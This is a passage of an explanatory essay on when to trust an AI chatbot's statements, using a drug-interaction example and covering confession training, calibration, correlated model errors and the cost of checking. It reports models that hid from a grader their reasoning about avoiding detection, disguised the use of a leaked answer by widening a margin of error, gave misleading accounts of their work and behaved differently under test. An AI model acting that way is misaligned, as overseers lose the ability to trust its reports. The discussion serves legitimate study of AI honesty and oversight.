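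The exercise involved hacking rather than answering questions, and AISI had removed protections that ordinary users have, so it is weak evidence about how often a chatbot misleads patients. It is stronger evidence that a model's stated reasons can be a poor guide to what it will do.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text reliably showed what produced the answer, an auditor could use it to check whether the model represented what it said as true, even on a question with no known answer.

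Several recent cases count against relying on a good record for statements nobody can check. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from the US security think tank IST, describes one from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model reasoned internally about how to keep a grader from noticing what it had done, and none of this appeared in its written reasoning.

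*Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises another episode involving the same model. An overly broad database query showed the model the correct answer to a problem, which it was not supposed to see. It submitted that answer, but widened its stated margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". A patient who saw such a margin would think it honestly stated the uncertainty. Anthropic did not see either behaviour in the final version of the model, and is fairly confident that both were attempts to complete a task by forbidden means rather than signs of a hidden goal.

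The false statements can be small and technical. When peralice skimmed the attempts that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's descriptions of its work were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in those descriptions differed slightly from the ones in the model's code, and the differences mattered.

Written reasoning can still be very revealing. After agents running on OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI ran its monitors over what the agents had written and found that the monitors were very effective at flagging the relevant activity. Auditors therefore have good evidence of deception if they find a plan to deceive in a model's reasoning, but they learn much less from finding no such plan, particularly if the model has information that people read what it writes.

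### Training models to confess

One reply is to train models directly for honesty. In a method OpenAI described in December 2025, a model answers and then, when asked, produces a second output called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated is not penalized for admitting it. In the case of the letter, the model admitted in its confession that the word counts were wrong.

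OpenAI tried this on a version of GPT-5 Thinking with tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the chance that the model broke its instructions and then did not confess was 4.4%.

That figure is a share of all responses, including those in which the model followed its instructions, so it understates the share of violations that the model did not disclose. If the model broke its instructions in half of its responses, it did not disclose roughly 9% of its violations. If it broke them in only a tenth, it did not disclose about 44%.

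In a further, more encouraging experiment, OpenAI deliberately trained a model with a weak judge that the model could fool. The model's answers looked better to the judge as they got worse, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than an invented one that will get past a judge. This is plausible for a letter, where the judge can count the words, but less plausible for an opinion about two unstudied drugs, where the judge would have little evidence to expose an invented account.

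Most of the violations the model failed to confess came from genuine confusion, such as not realising it had made a mistake. The method is therefore more effective against deception than against ignorance. The honest chatbot that calls an unstudied pair safe has nothing to confess, because it has followed its instructions as far as it can tell. OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept and stresses that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

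A model can also follow its instructions and still say something false. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests models whose developers trained them to censor certain subjects. It asks such a model whether its last response contained inaccuracies or left out key facts. If the model defends the response as consistent with its policies, that does not count as a confession. This is the right standard for a patient, who needs to know whether the answer is true rather than whether it complied with a company's rules.

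### Internal states

Researchers can also try to bypass what a model says by examining the numerical activity inside it. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell two kinds of internal state apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained probes on six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. At each model's best layer, a probe would rank a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time. The models therefore carry some trace of the difference even when they don't mention it, but this doesn't show that the trace affects their answers.

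In its audits, Anthropic checks whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examines each transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the awareness shaped what the model did. A score of 6 or more means the readouts link the awareness to a particular choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the test results for it.

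One way to find out is to steer the model, altering its internal state so that it treats a test as real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to add certain notes to its code in tests but not in real use. Steering it towards real use reduced this behaviour. The researchers knew what to look for because they had trained the model to behave this way. When Abdelnabi and Salem steered test awareness in other models in 2025, safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

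Internal evidence is valuable because a model probably has less control over its internal states than over its words. But researchers have to validate a lie detector on statements they already know to be lies. To trust it on statements nobody can check, they must assume that lying looks the same inside the model in both cases. This is the same inference from checkable statements to uncheckable ones that people make when they trust a chatbot because of its good record.

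### Checks the model cannot recognise

If a chatbot can't tell which of its answers people will check, it can't be honest only in those. A hospital could word questions with known answers like real patients' messages, mix them in with the real ones, and mark the chatbot's replies.

A clean record is much weaker evidence of honesty if a chatbot can spot the checks, as some invented figures show. Suppose one deceives patients in 2% of conversations. If it can't spot any of 300 hidden checks, its chance of completing them all without a recorded lie is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. If it spots nine in ten and answers those honestly, it can fail only the other 30, and its chance of a clean record rises to about 55%.

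Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built simulated working conditions that none of the models they tested could reliably tell from real use, and found no confirmed case of sabotage. The result covers only the scenarios they tried and the models of that time. UK AISI also cautions that a sophisticated model might misbehave only when confident of success, and the method might not catch that.

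Even if a hospital disguises its tests so that a model can't distinguish them from real use, the model may still be able to tell when nobody knows the answer to a question. It could then be honest about every drug that has been studied, both in tests and in real use, and tell patients whatever pleased them about the rest. To catch this, testers need questions that have known answers but look unanswerable to the model. They could base these on results that a drug company has collected but not yet published, as long as the model has no access to them.

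### Facts that come to light later

Where no such results exist, people can record a chatbot's answers and wait. A statement that nobody can check today may be easy to check in five years, and the chatbot cannot predict with certainty which statements those will be.

Anthropic has already revised its view of its models in light of later events. In September 2026 it described four incidents in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. Anthropic then searched old transcripts for similar cases, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no others as serious, though Claude may miss behavior it is inclined to excuse. After disclosures about such incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for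 Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low".

Waiting to see whether statements prove true has two drawbacks. The statements that can eventually be checked may not be typical of those that can't. Developers also replace their models every few months, so by the time a five-year trial has results, patients will be asking a different chatbot.

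The record would then have to carry over from old models to new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with the company's earlier models as evidence that current ones are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. The argument has some force if the company trains and tests its new models in much the same way as the old ones. But the report also lists as a limitation that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and in that case even a long record of honest models would be poor evidence about the next one.

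## How much weight to give a trusted AI's statement

Someone who trusts a chatbot may still have their own reasons to disagree with it. Suppose a hospital pharmacy's tests show that a chatbot answers 95% of yes-or-no questions about drug interactions correctly, and it tells a patient that their antibiotic and blood pressure tablets are safe together. The patient has read a worried post online about the combination and remembers feeling faint on a similar antibiotic last year. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasons should still count once a source has earned trust. Some hold that the source's statement replaces them, and others that the patient should weigh them together with the statement.

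### Replacing one's own reasons

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a political authority's commands preempt people's own reasons for acting, and Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. According to Zagzebski, an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces their other reasons on the matter, though the person doesn't have to forget them.

The main argument for preemption appeals to track records. As Jäger explains in *Epistemic Authority* (2022), Raz thought that people who adopt an authority's judgments can lower their error rate to the authority's, but only if they let its judgments preempt their own entirely. If the patient alone would be right on 60% of drug questions, always following the chatbot raises that to 95%. Following it only some of the time, at random, gives a figure in between.

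But people don't overrule a source at random. Suppose the patient's doubts are ten times as common when the chatbot is wrong as when it is right. When the patient has a doubt, the odds that the chatbot is right fall from 19 to 1 (95%) to 1.9 to 1 (about 66%). The chatbot is still more likely right than wrong, so Raz's argument is correct about which answer the patient should accept, but not about how confident the patient should be. At 66%, the patient has good reason to phone a pharmacist before taking the tablets, which might not be the case at 95%.

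The total evidence view can explain the phone call. On this view, an authority's word is a strong reason that people add to the reasons they already have. Jäger supports it with a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly a certain route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense and told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed. But his calculations seem to have been good, and the instructor seems not to have known about them, so it is hard to see why Bocheński should have given them no weight.

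Some critics, including Jäger, accept preemption when the layperson has no idea of the answer and knows that the authority is highly reliable. Many patients are in that position, but the dispute matters for those who know something relevant.

### Artificial epistemic authorities

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this debate to AI systems. Lange adopts a definition of an epistemic authority as a source that is much better placed than a particular person to find the truth in some field, that is able and prepared to help that person find it, and that the person correctly recognises as such. He thinks some AI systems could qualify if authority depends on reliability rather than on having beliefs, and he calls these systems artificial epistemic authorities. "AI preemptionism" is the view that such a system's output should replace the user's own reasons.

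Lange argues that three standard objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI system. One is that authorities don't know everything. When a system has impressive statistics and hidden workings, users may assume it has already taken their reasons into account. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) offers some evidence of such overconfidence, citing research in India in which users often treated AI judgments as correct and safe whatever the stakes.

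Another objection, from Jennifer Lackey, is that people raised among extremists will choose extremists as their authorities, and preemption then requires them to set aside any reason they have for doubt. Lange thinks AI systems make this worse, because they can shape what users see and they show no hesitation or self-doubt. Jäger replies to Lackey that an extremist leader isn't really better placed to know the truth, and so isn't an authority under any definition that requires this. The same reply applies to a bad chatbot, but it gives little practical help to a patient who can't tell a bad chatbot from a good one.

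Finally, critics say that preemption makes people give up good grounds for their beliefs. A physician who defers to an AI diagnosis without knowing what led to it has set aside their own medical reasoning and has no other reasoning to replace it. This objection is strongest against systems that output only a conclusion. Chatbots usually give reasons, although these may not reflect how the system reached its answer.

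Lange's alternative is a version of the total evidence view. The user should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system may well not have considered.

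Otherwise, the user defers. The patient's memory of feeling faint meets the last condition if the chatbot doesn't know about it. The online post probably doesn't meet it, because a chatbot that has learned from medical texts and can search the web likely has better information about the combination than the post does.

Lange claims several advantages for this account. It gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on ethics, since somebody has to notice when one of the four conditions applies. It explains why distrusting an unproven system can be reasonable. It is also meant to keep experts from losing their skills by requiring them to stay alert. That last claim is doubtful, because people don't necessarily stay alert when a rule requires it. In the experiments on reliance, many people didn't check even when checking took one click.

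The rule is also in tension with the view it is meant to express. Lange says an AI system's output should be one reason among others, but under the rule, when none of the four conditions applies, the user simply defers, as a preemptionist would.

### What the system has already considered

The best defence of preemption is Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority*, which argues that an expert has normally considered all the evidence a layperson has, and has weighed it more competently. If the layperson adds that evidence to the expert's judgment, the result will differ at least slightly from the expert's view. That difference will most likely be a mistake, because the layperson is either counting the same evidence twice or giving weight to something the expert had good reason to dismiss.

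Grundmann compares this with a familiar defeater. Someone who sees objects that look red and then learns that they are under a red light can no longer use their colour impressions as evidence, however vivid those are. The impressions remain, just as a physician who defers to an AI diagnosis keeps their medical knowledge and can use it on the next case. This greatly weakens the complaint that deferring means giving up good grounds.

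The defence applies only when the layperson has no reason to think that they have relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgment depends on matters outside their field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. Grundmann thinks these conditions usually hold when laypeople consult experts. With chatbots, the first condition often fails. A physician can examine the patient and read the patient's notes, but many chatbots have only what the patient types. The defence also requires a reason to think that the source weighed the evidence well, and a test record shows only that its answers were usually right.

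It is therefore reasonable for the AI's statement to preempt what the patient has read about the two drugs, but not what only the patient knows about their own body. Lange's fourth condition leads to the same conclusion.

The two sides still differ over statements that seem absurd. Lackey holds that a layperson may reject a trusted expert's statement because it is obviously false. Grundmann disagrees, because true statements can seem absurd to people without training. For example, a rope around the equator that was lengthened by 12 metres could hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round. Laypeople may reject an expert's statement for reasons from outside the expert's field, such as that other experts disagree or that the advice is physically impossible to follow.

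Lackey's position is more plausible for chatbots than for human experts, because chatbots' abilities are so uneven. If an answer looks absurd, the patient should at least consult another source.

### Whether medical AI can be an authority

Some philosophers deny that a medical AI system can be an authority, however accurate it is. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, base this view on the kind of knowledge such systems provide. They follow Dylan Mirek Popowicz, who argues that a physician's authority comes from mastering a method of inquiry. A good physician can give a patient the correct answer and also explain what counts as a good reason for choosing a treatment. Medicine forms and tests hypotheses to find causes, whereas machine learning finds correlations in large amounts of data. Kerasidou and Kerasidou conclude that machine learning should remain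 a tool under the authority of medical practice as long as medicine aims to explain why something is so.

The philosopher Alex John London has objected that physicians often don't know why their treatments work either. They prescribe lithium to stabilise mood, for example, although it is unclear why it works. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine treats such gaps as problems to solve, using randomised trials and other methods.

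They could make the stronger reply that a randomised trial can show that lithium causes an improvement even if nobody knows the mechanism, whereas a correlation in hospital records can't. The neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk had found a real correlation, but acting on it would have harmed those patients. The argument is therefore persuasive about systems that recommend treatment based on correlations alone, but much weaker for diagnosis, where a sign can be reliable without causing the disease. The British body NICE has approved a system for detecting skin cancer that can work autonomously, and the system's assessment of a mole can deserve belief even if it can't explain cancer.

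The argument also fits chatbots less well than it fits systems trained on patient records. When a chatbot says that clarithromycin slows the breakdown of amlodipine, it is repeating a causal finding that pharmacologists made using medicine's usual methods, so any authority the statement has comes from their work.

### Updating on a statement

Probability theory shows how much a statement should change someone's mind. Let H be a claim and S the event that an AI system asserts it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the claim after the assertion:

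P(H given S) = P(H) × P(S given H) ÷ [P(H) × P(S given H) + P(not-H) × P(S given not-H)]

Suppose the patient thinks there is a 0.2 chance that two medicines interact dangerously, and the chatbot says they do. The probability that it would say this is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The rule then puts the chance of a dangerous interaction at 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. In a thousand such cases, the chatbot would flag 180 of the 200 dangerous pairs and 80 of the 800 safe ones.

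A chatbot that is right 90% of the time can thus make a claim that is only 69% likely to be true. If it had called the pair safe, the chance of danger would have dropped to under 3%. How much to believe a claim depends on how likely it was beforehand as well as on how reliable the source is.

This seems to support the total evidence view, because the patient's prior belief stays in the calculation. But suppose the chatbot reports a 69% chance of danger, and that estimate already accounts for how common such interactions are. A patient who treats the figure as new evidence and combines it with the same prior of 0.2 will get 36%, having counted the rarity of interactions twice. In this case, Grundmann is right that the patient should just adopt the chatbot's figure.

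Jäger describes Katherine Dormandy's argument for keeping one's own reasons. Suppose an authority believes a claim, a layperson has another reason for it, and neither the belief nor the reason makes the other less likely. The claim should then be more probable given both than given the authority's belief alone. This doesn't follow when the authority gives a well-founded probability that already reflects the layperson's reason. It may well follow when the authority says only "yes", since that could mean 55% or 99%, and the layperson's reason may be a clue to which.

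### When several AI systems agree

A second opinion should count for a lot if it is independent. Suppose another chatbot, as reliable as the first and with unrelated errors, also says that the two medicines interact. The odds of danger started at 1 to 4, and each chatbot's statement multiplies them by nine, because each is nine times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false. After both statements, the odds are just over 20 to 1, a probability of about 0.95.

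If the second chatbot is a copy of the first and always gives the same answer, its agreement adds nothing, so the probability stays at 0.69. If it copies the first half the time and judges independently the other half, the probability rises to about 0.80. Goldman's point about the guru's followers therefore applies by degrees, since the second chatbot's agreement adds less the more often it copies the first.

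Users often can't tell how closely two AI systems are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although no public information links the two models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

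*k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, and the models are now old, so a panel answering factual questions today might do better. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar result with ten other models, which were together equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

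Agreement between AIs is more informative when a question has many possible wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that in competition mathematics, whole panels of models almost never agreed on a wrong answer. On graduate-level science questions they did so 3% of the time, because models from different developers had the same misconceptions. Agreement is less informative on a yes-or-no question about two medicines, since any two chatbots that get it wrong must give the same answer.

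Disagreement among AI advisers may be less alarming than it looks. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated what users would see if they consulted independent, equally accurate advisers. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will be on each side in about 61% of cases. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority in an 8–6 split has an 84.5% chance of being right. The chance is the same when only two such advisers are consulted and they agree, because under these assumptions only the size of the lead matters.

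### Measuring stated confidence

Someone who knows only a chatbot's overall accuracy rate has to give all its answers the same weight. The chatbot could be more helpful by stating its confidence in each answer, provided that its confidence is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the statements it makes with 70% confidence are true.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use three measures. The calibration gap is average confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence. It can hide errors that cancel out, as when a model is overconfident about drugs and equally underconfident about diets. Expected calibration error avoids some of this by sorting answers into bands of similar confidence and averaging the size of the gap in each band, but the result depends on how researchers draw the bands.

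The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions with 90% confidence and gets seven right. Each right answer scores 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for an average of 0.25. If it had stated 70% confidence, the average would have been 0.21. A model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it really assigns to being right.

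Good calibration alone is not enough, because a program that calls every drug pair safe is perfectly calibrated if its stated confidence equals the share of pairs that are safe.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence would score 0.1875.

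| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| A human volunteer with internet access and one minute a question | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| Random guessing at 25% confidence | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing because they were so confident when wrong, even though several of them were reasonably accurate. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always do better than older ones. Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, was by far the worst.

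All three companies have released stronger models since. The questions were also unlike those a patient would ask, and one volunteer provides little basis for comparison with people. Still, the results show that a patient can't assume a chatbot is right 90% of the time when it says it is "90% sure", or that because one model's stated confidence is reliable, a cheaper model's from the same company will be too.

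### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace confident falsehoods to how developers train and score models. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Some errors arise in the initial training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

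Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 5% chance of being right does better by guessing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers who compete on these scores have a reason to build models that guess instead of admitting ignorance.

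Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would lose 1 point on average by answering, so it should say that it doesn't know. One that is 95% likely to be right would gain half a point on average.

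The proposal suits medical questions well because a hospital could set the target according to how much harm a mistake would do. But it can't give a model more knowledge, and it works only if the tests developers care about use it. Kalai and colleagues also point out that giving models a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

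Models may have better information about their own accuracy than they report. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal states, but the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the output to match the internal estimate brought stated confidence much closer to actual accuracy. For the models studied, developers can therefore fix part of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by changing how the models report confidence, without giving them new knowledge.

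### Confidence as testimony

Calibration may also be the wrong standard, or at least an incomplete one. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that a sentence such as "I'm 95% sure" is testimony rather than a measurement. We judge a witness partly by their reasons and by whether they become less sure when those reasons weaken. The paper applies the same standard to models that describe images. Their confidence should fit the reasons they give, respond to evidence against the claim or those reasons, and agree with what the image shows.

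The paper tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 30 images. The tests involved adding visual noise, covering parts of the picture, challenging the model's answer in words, or pressing it without giving a reason. The model gave specific reasons based on what was visible, but its stated confidence stayed near the maximum when the images became slightly worse, even though the evidence it cited had become weaker. Because the test covered only 30 images and one model, the result is an illustration rather than a general finding.

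An average can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a model says it is 90% sure about every image, and is right on 98% of clear images and 82% of blurred ones. If half the images are blurred, the model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell a good answer from a doubtful one. Researchers could detect this by measuring calibration separately for clear and blurred images, so the paper's objection is partly to averaging. They could also run the paper's tests without accepting that a model can testify, since the tests only compare what the model says before and after the evidence changes.

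The patient has another reason to want a chatbot that responds to counter-evidence. The easiest way to combine the memory of feeling faint with the chatbot's knowledge of pharmacology is to tell the chatbot about the episode. Lange suggests this as one way for users to bring in reasons that a system hasn't considered. This works only if the chatbot revises its answer when it is given relevant information and keeps its answer when a user merely asks "Are you sure?"

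A hospital pharmacy could test whether the chatbot changes its answer only when it should. It could ask about the same two drugs three times: with no further details, for a patient with kidney disease, and with a user who objects but gives no reason. If the chatbot passes, the patient can report everything relevant and then defer to the reply, and it will hardly matter whether this counts as preemption or total evidence. If the chatbot fails, the patient has to weigh the faintness against its answer without its help, and would do better to ask a pharmacist.

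## Costs and blind spots of checking and of trust

A patient can ask a pharmacist about one doubtful answer from a chatbot. A hospital whose chatbot answers thousands of questions would have to pay pharmacists to check every answer, and might get little for the money if the chatbot is nearly always right. Whether to check the answers or trust the chatbot depends partly on how much checking costs and how many errors it would catch.

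### When a check pays for itself

Let *p* be the share of answers that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong answers that a check detects, *L* the loss when a wrong answer gets through, and *c* the cost of a check. An unchecked answer costs *pL* on average. A checked answer costs *c* plus *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, the average loss from errors that the check misses. Checking is therefore cheaper when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

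Suppose a check costs $5 and detects 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs $500. Checking pays if the error rate is above 5 ÷ (0.8 × 500), which is 1.25%. For 1,000 answers, the expected costs are:

| Error rate | Wrong answers | Check all | Check none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | $5,000 for checks + $2,000 for 4 missed errors = $7,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.5% | 5 | $5,000 for checks + $500 for 1 missed error = $5,500 | $2,500 |

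At the lower rate, checking everything would prevent four of the five errors, but the hospital would be spending $5,000 to save $2,000.

False alarms raise the error rate above which checking is worth its cost. If the pharmacists also reject 1% of correct answers, and each mistaken rejection costs $100 to sort out, that rate is about 1.5%.

Under this rule, checking is better in some cases and trust in others. A chatbot's answers about drug interactions may need checking when its answers about visiting hours don't, even if it gets both wrong equally often, because a poisoning does much more harm than a wasted trip.

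### Learning the error rate by checking

To use the rule, the hospital needs to know the error rate, which it has to learn by checking. A check on a randomly chosen answer finds an error with probability *pd*. At the threshold, this is 0.0125 × 0.8, or 1%. By the 3/*n* rule, the hospital therefore needs about 300 checks that find nothing, at a cost of about $1,500, to support an error rate below 1.25% with 95% confidence. (If checks never missed an error, about 240 would be enough.)

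Even a chatbot accurate enough to trust will usually fail this test. With a true error rate of 0.5%, it has only a 30% chance of getting through 300 checks without a detected error. The hospital can then extend the trial, since one error in about 470 checks supports the same conclusion. It could also lower its standard and stop after about 100 clean checks, if it only wants to minimize average cost and starts out treating every error rate as equally likely. The stricter standard makes sense if trusting a bad chatbot would be worse than checking a good one for too long.

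The cost of a trial matters less when it is spread over more answers. Suppose the error rate is 0.5%, and the hospital checks the first 300 answers and trusts the rest. Over 1,000 answers, this costs $3,400, which is more than checking none but much less than checking all. Over 100,000 answers, the trial adds less than half a percent to the cost of never checking. But if the developer replaces the model after 300 answers, the hospital will have checked every answer and must start again.

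The hospital can apply the rule without knowing how good its checks are, because *pd* is just how often a check finds an error. Since 100 checks cost as much as one error, checking is worth the money if it finds more than one error per 100 checks. However, a pharmacist who never noticed a mistake would give any chatbot a perfect record. Under the rule, the hospital would be right to stop paying for those checks, but the chatbot's answers might still be unsafe to believe. To find out how often its pharmacists miss errors, the hospital can plant known errors among the answers and count how many they catch.

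### What the sum leaves out

Some possible losses are so large that the hospital has to check the answer however good the chatbot's test record is. If a wrong answer could cost $5 million, the threshold falls to one error in 800,000, and the hospital would need about three million clean checks to show that the chatbot was below it. One check isn't enough, because a fifth of the errors would still get through. A second check that also detects 80% of errors, independently of the first, would reduce that to 4%.

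The rule also assumes that whoever pays for the checks bears the losses. If patients bear $400 of each $500 loss and the company that runs the chatbot bears $100, checking saves the company money only when the error rate is above 6.25%. At a 2% error rate, the company will not check, although each $5 check would prevent $8 of losses on average. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) warns that it can be rational for firms to deploy systems nobody has verified, because the firms keep the gains while others share the risk.

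An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors are clustered. A rate of 0.5% could mean five wrong answers in every thousand, or 199 perfect batches of a thousand and one in which every answer is wrong. The average cost is the same, but the bad batch costs $500,000 at once. Checking five answers in each batch would almost certainly expose the bad one, unless the checkers shared the mistake. A hospital that had stopped checking after 300 answers without an error might not learn of the bad batch until patients reported problems.

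A few random checks each week would also help if the developer changed the model without telling anyone. Suppose the change raises the error rate from 0.5% to 5%. With 20 checks a week, the hospital would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one error within three weeks. By then, many patients would have read wrong answers.

### Whether the reasoning is circular

Trust in the chatbot is based on past checks, which require trusting other sources. The pharmacist checks an answer against a database, trusts the database because of its editors, and trusts the editors because of the journals they read.

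C. A. J. Coady raised a similar objection to global reductionists, who want reasons, independent of testimony, to think that testimony is generally reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hearer who may need Bill to confirm what Alice said, and Carly to confirm that Bill can be trusted. If the hearer then asks Alice or Bill about Carly, the reasoning is circular. If the hearer asks Donald instead, someone else has to confirm that Donald can be trusted.

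Local reductionists have an answer, because they only ask whether this speaker is reliable about this kind of thing. Someone whose friend often announces a new puppy can go and see it, but the patient can't check a drug interaction that way. Even the chatbot's test scores reach the patient as testimony from the people who ran the tests, so a strict local reductionist would have to say that the patient isn't justified in believing either the chatbot or the pharmacist.

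Even a formal proof can be hard to check independently. When Kevin Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. Xena recounts that he then compiled it on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic had given him access to. He therefore relied on the company for the hardware he used to check its claim. There is no sign that this affected the result, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

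In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a purer version of the difficulty. A compiler turns readable source code into software a machine can run. Thompson's rigged compiler inserted a back door into the login program and rigged every new copy of the compiler the same way. A person could read the source code of both programs line by line and find nothing wrong.

David Wheeler later showed how to expose such a compiler. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect program bit by bit. A match shows that the suspect program does what its source code describes. The second compiler needn't be trustworthy, as long as it doesn't contain a trick that works on this program. So a check can provide good evidence even when it relies on two sources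 that are both open to doubt, as long as they would probably disagree if one of them were wrong.

The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means in Lean, and Xena reports knowing of nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. The strongest evidence that the code states the right theorem is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

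That is reasonable evidence, though it may sound circular. If a definition were wrong, the list would probably be wrong too, and there would be nothing to prove. Xena gives a simpler case, a coded version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows all the numbers to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and no proof of it will compile. This safeguard catches only mistakes that make a statement false. The mistake in Karazoupis's faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture made the statement too easy to prove, so the proof succeeded.

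A circle of trust is vicious when its members would agree whether or not they were right. If a hospital chose an AI checker because it agreed with the chatbot, then cited the checker's approval as evidence for the chatbot, the hospital would have learned almost nothing about drugs. A trial in which researchers measured volunteers' blood pressure breaks the circle, because the measurements could have contradicted everyone. The patient never sees those measurements, so Coady's objection succeeds against the demand that each person have independent grounds. But a community can still have such grounds and pass on the results.

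### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 as the work of an internal AI model on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for the proof checker Lean, but the three withdrawn ones did not.

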